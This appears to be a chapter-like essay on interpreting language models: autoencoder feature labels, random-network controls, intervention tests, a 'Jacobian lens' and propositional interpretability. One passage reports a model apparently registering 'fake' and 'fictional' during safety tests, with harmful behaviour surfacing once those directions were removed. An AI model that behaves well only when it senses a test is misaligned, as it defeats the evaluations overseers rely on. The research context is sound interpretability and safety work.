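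In the second autoencoder, the feature (1, 0) responds to "salt" and "seven" but not to "short". Anyone who looked at the passages that activate it would label it "words that begin with S", because those passages would not show the exception. David Chanin and colleagues found cases like this in real language models and called them *feature absorption*. The network in the example does represent that "short" begins with S, so the gap is in the autoencoder's description of the network.

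The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on the random numbers used to start its training. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only these numbers. In one set of 131,000 features, only about 30% turned up again in an autoencoder with a different start.

A label therefore describes one feature of one autoencoder. Whether the network's activations point in that feature's direction on a given text is still a fact about the network. But "the network has a feature for Einstein" is a stronger claim, and splitting and absorption give reasons to doubt that a network has a single list of features. Choosing a set of features means choosing a grouping, like choosing the variables in the tiny exclusive-or network, and people do this before they describe any feature in words.

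### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A good score could also reflect the texts rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained one set of autoencoders on the normal models and others on three random versions:

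- the model as it was before training began,
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, drawn so that each matrix kept its original average and spread, and
- the same, except that the model kept its trained token vectors.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector each time a token occurred. They used a version of Llama 3.1 to label 100 features per autoencoder. To score a label, they marked tokens in passages and had the language model predict which markings fitted the feature.

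In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

One possible reason is that random layers don't destroy the information in their input. Every occurrence of "papers" starts out with the same vector, and if a vector is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by any matrix W gives a sum of the same features in new directions:

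W(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂) = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂)

ReLU complicates this, but the structure mostly survived in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, and random layers may even have made it clearer. The researchers leave open how much of the effect this explains.

In an untrained model, the autoencoders found features that responded to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. One responded to "papers", whether the text was about academic papers, abrasive papers or the papers for a vehicle. Another responded to "trainers", and the language model that labelled it began the label with "Nouns denoting people who train others". That meaning fitted only some of the cases, since one of the passages that activated the feature most was an advertisement for sports shoes.

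The feature does respond to the word "papers", so that label isn't false. But the untrained network doesn't use this information for any task, so by Jacqueline Harding's criteria the feature doesn't represent the word. Scores of this kind measure only whether the information is present.

Heap and colleagues also measured whether a feature's activity was concentrated on one token or spread over many. In the trained models it became more spread out in later layers, while in the random versions it stayed on one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had high-scoring features that were active on many different words. They conclude that this difference doesn't show up in average scores, and they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing special from trained models. In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues could also tell trained one-layer models from random ones by their scores, and Adam Karvonen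 and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more of a chess game's structure from trained models than from random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues used an ordinary trained model and put the randomness into the autoencoder instead, forcing each feature's direction to stay close to its random starting direction. In their main comparison, the labels of these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal ones.

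This is less damaging than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8, or an angle of up to 37 degrees. A direction can stay that close to its start and still have an overlap of 0.6 with something useful that it has learned, far more than the overlap of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed entirely at random which inputs each feature responds to, only about 30% of the features had labels that scored above 0.7. So the scores can reveal that this part of the autoencoder has learned nothing, but not that it has learned only partially.

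They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, although the activations they rebuilt accounted for 71% of the variance. The fourth type found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations quite well using features that weren't used to make them.

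#### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance. Korznikov and colleagues point out that a set of 73,728 features also provides many opportunities for chance matches.

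*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and co-authors, proposes a control for such cases. Researchers should run the same analysis on many networks with random weights and count how often it does at least as well there as on the trained network. With 100 random networks, the *p*-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / 101

If none of them does as well, p is about 0.01. The paper applies the test to probes rather than labels:

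| What the probe predicts | Model | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer clearly better, though all beat guessing |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers clearly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia, 160 million weights | Final layers clearly better |

In the third experiment, the random networks kept their trained token vectors, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. Comparing the trained network with random guessing would have made its layers appear to add information that was already in the token vectors. However, even if a middle layer of BERT beats random networks at identifying parts of speech and an early layer doesn't, the early layer may still contain the information.

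Defenders of current methods can reply that each of these failures calls for a better method rather than statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that most of the proposed improvements, such as limiting what a probe can memorise, are themselves statistical remedies. It also argues that researchers who believe a network has one true explanation have the most to gain from checking whether their evidence rules out the alternatives. This seems right. Flexible alignment maps, which found algorithms in untrained networks, would fail a comparison with random networks. But that comparison is only a first check, because a label could pass it and still describe something that the trained network never uses.

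### Testing a label by changing the feature

An intervention can test a label if the label implies how the output should change, but a label on its own rarely does. Someone who knows only that h2 in the tiny network is a "both-on detector" can't tell whether raising h2 will raise or lower the output. They also need to know how the output unit uses h2.

Some tests that involve interventions don't test labels. In one used by Korznikov and colleagues, researchers replace some of a model's features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan, without also giving Japanese as the language spoken there. A training procedure selects the features to replace according to what works, so nobody has to read a label. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72, while autoencoders whose directions stayed entirely random scored 0.57 to 0.62.

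*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known study in which labels did yield predictions. The researchers approximated parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with millions of learned features, labelled the relevant ones, and traced how the features influence one another. To complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model seemed to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin, although "Texas" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. If the labels are right, replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did when the researchers tried it.

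The prediction here depends on what the labels mean. If the features had only had serial numbers, a researcher could have learned the result of the swap only by running the model. With the labels and a little geography, anyone can predict it, and can do the same for Georgia or Ohio. The exact wording of the labels doesn't matter, but the researchers weren't free to choose any meanings they liked. Someone who exchanged the two labels would have expected the original sentence to lead to Sacramento. The model's behaviour rules out that labelling, once it is settled that the output token "Austin" names a city in Texas.

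This evidence calls for caution because people grouped the features by hand and decided how strongly to change them. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A successful swap doesn't show that the features respond to Texas in every context where the label would apply. Still, it's hard to explain why the model would answer "Sacramento" after the swap if the labels described nothing in it.

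Failed predictions are harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Removing A doesn't change the output, because B still copies X, so a researcher might conclude that the network ignores A. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the network does respond to A. Large networks have many such backups, so a label can be right even if removing the feature has no effect.

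### Words from the model's own vocabulary

In the studies described so far, a person or a second language model chose the words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that takes them from the network itself, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method looks for the words that an activation makes a model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

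They start with the main vector that passes from layer to layer. They calculate how a small change to this vector in some layer would change the vector in the final layer, at the same place in the text and at all later places. They average the results over places and over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer. In symbols, with h for the vector in that layer,

J = average of ∂(final vector)/∂h

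A language model has a table W that turns its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying h by J, making the usual adjustment for length, and then applying W therefore gives a ranked list of words for h, a vector from the middle of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call this the *Jacobian lens*, because a matrix of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. The averaging is meant to separate what a model is *able* to put into words from what it is about to write.

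The lens also gives every token a direction in each layer, so researchers can exchange one word for another. In a simplified example, "soccer" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "rugby" has (1, 1, 0). The vector (4, 1, 5) then contains 3 of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby". Swapping these amounts changes the vector to (4, 3, 5). The last number, which is unrelated to either sport, stays at 5.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word ranked high in the lens. When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In 88% of trials across 14 categories, such swaps moved a word from outside the model's ten most likely answers into the top five.

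They acknowledge that this result is less surprising than it looks, because the method selects directions by their effect on output words. In a more informative test, they divided the vector for a whole concept, such as a country or an animal, into a sum of a few word directions and a remainder. The sum accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

| What they exchanged | New word among the top five answers |
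|---|---|
| Single word directions | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector made of word directions | 59% |
| The remainder, at equal strength | 5% |

When they also prevented the remainder from affecting the word directions in later layers, its effect disappeared. So this small part carries nearly all of what the model can report about a concept.

The lens also picked up calculations that the model did not write out. The model was supposed to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven", neither of which appeared in the text. The words the lens shows are related to what the model does as well as what it reports. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had detected that it was being tested. Removing the directions for these words sometimes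 brought out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before.

Most of these experiments are Anthropic's work on its own models, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic invited comments from several experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report that the paper was still changing during their exchanges with one of the researchers, partly in response to their questions. Outsiders can also try the method on open models, as the article *J-Space* does with a small example.

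#### Whether such a description is still external

With the lens, nobody has to think of a description. The network's weights determine which word belongs to which direction, and the researchers mainly choose the prompts to average over. If the lens shows "nine", this means that the activation tends to make the model write "nine".

However, a list of tokens doesn't by itself give their meanings. If we renumbered the vocabulary consistently, the lens would return new numbers in the same places, and we would need the new list to read them. The token "nine" means nine because of how people write English, both in the training texts and when they use the model. A researcher doesn't add that meaning when reading the output. At the start, we defined an *external semantics* as one that structure, training and use leave open, and they don't seem to leave the meaning of "nine" open. A description in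 the model's own vocabulary is therefore external to the weights but not, in that sense, to the network as people have trained and use it.

It is also a rough description. The basic lens works only with single tokens, and many concepts have no token of their own. A token can also be ambiguous. When the model had to think about citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list, and only other tokens on the list, such as "lemon" and "fruit", suggested that it meant the fruit rather than the colour.

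In the result most relevant to the whole question, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage that had to continue with an adjective. When they asked only for the next word, the model produced an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while the model was still reading the passage. The model's answers depended on the grammatical category in both cases. So a network can use a distinction without being in a state that tends to produce the word for it. A researcher who labeled this part of the network "adjective" would be using a word that the model was not ready to produce when asked only for the next word.

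### From words to beliefs and goals

Even a perfect list of the concepts active in a language model would not show how they combine into a *proposition*, something that can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active. It might represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, the words "John", "loves" and "Mary" don't show who loves whom until each is given a role.

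A proposition alone isn't enough to describe a feature either. A system that represents that some group of people is often refused loans may believe that this happens or have it as a goal. Philosophers call states such as belief, desire and intention *propositional attitudes*. The Jacobian lens has the same problem. Words such as "manipulation" turned up in Anthropic's safety tests, but the word alone doesn't show whether the model plans to manipulate someone or has noticed an attempt to manipulate it.

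Chalmers therefore proposes a long-term project he calls *thought logging*, a running record of the most relevant propositional attitudes in an AI system. He distinguishes currently active attitudes, which would be in the activations, from standing ones, which would be in the weights. To avoid a dispute about whether machines have minds, he allows generalised versions of belief and desire. A thermostat can then represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it should be 70, without implying that it thinks.

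#### Radical interpretation

Chalmers traces the project to two philosophers of the 1970s. Donald Davidson asked how we could work out what people believe, want and mean from their behaviour alone, a problem he called *radical interpretation*. In 1974, David Lewis restated the problem for an imaginary man named Karl. We know everything about Karl as a physical system and have to "solve for the rest", meaning his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Interpretability researchers are in almost exactly this position with neural networks.

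The standard objection is that the problem has too many solutions. For behaviour alone, one can prove this with an example. Suppose somebody decides whether to take an umbrella by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Here are two interpretations of the same person:

| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.2 |
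| Value of an umbrella in rain, in dry weather | 4, 2 | 10, 1.25 |
| Value of no umbrella in rain, in dry weather | 0, 4 | 0, 2.5 |
| Total for taking an umbrella | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Total for leaving it | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

The second interpretation multiplies every value in rain by 2.5 and every value in dry weather by 0.625, which exactly offsets the change in probability. The same kind of rescaling works for every other choice that depends on the rain, and for any probability between 0 and 1. So we can't tell from the person's choices how likely they think rain is unless we assume something about their values, such as that money is worth the same to them in any weather.

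Lewis and Davidson both added constraints, such as preferring solutions on which people are mostly reasonable and believe what someone in their position would believe. Davidson accepted that several solutions would remain, and compared them to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. But Lewis thought that if two seriously different solutions met all the known constraints, we must not have found all the constraints yet.

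A critic could say that these constraints bring in meaning from outside, because they express the interpreter's idea of what is reasonable. Lewis would answer that they are part of what "belief" and "desire" mean, so a state that violated them badly would not be a belief. That answer works better for people than for language models, which might combine attitudes in ways that would be bizarre in a person. Chalmers expects that the familiar categories may need refining.

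Lewis has an advantage over Davidson because looking inside the system helps. A thermostat turns on the heating when its sensor reads lower than its dial. From its behaviour alone, we could say that it represents a room at 60 degrees as 60 and has a goal of 70, or that it represents the room as 65 and has a goal of 75. If we open it, we find one part that varies with the room's temperature and another that stays where someone set it, so we can at least tell the representation from the goal. Similarly, if a network had a state that tracked the chance of rain and also determined the forecast it gave when asked, the first interpretation in the table might fit its workings while the second did not. Intervening on that state should then change both the forecast and the choice of umbrella.

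The remaining ambiguity would not matter if the competing interpretations agreed on what a network would do on every input and after every intervention. Choosing the wrong one would then never lead to a wrong prediction, and Davidson's comparison with temperature scales would be apt. But researchers can run only a limited number of inputs and interventions. They might interpret a model as aiming to help or as aiming to win approval, and both interpretations may fit every result they have but lead to different predictions about its later behavior.
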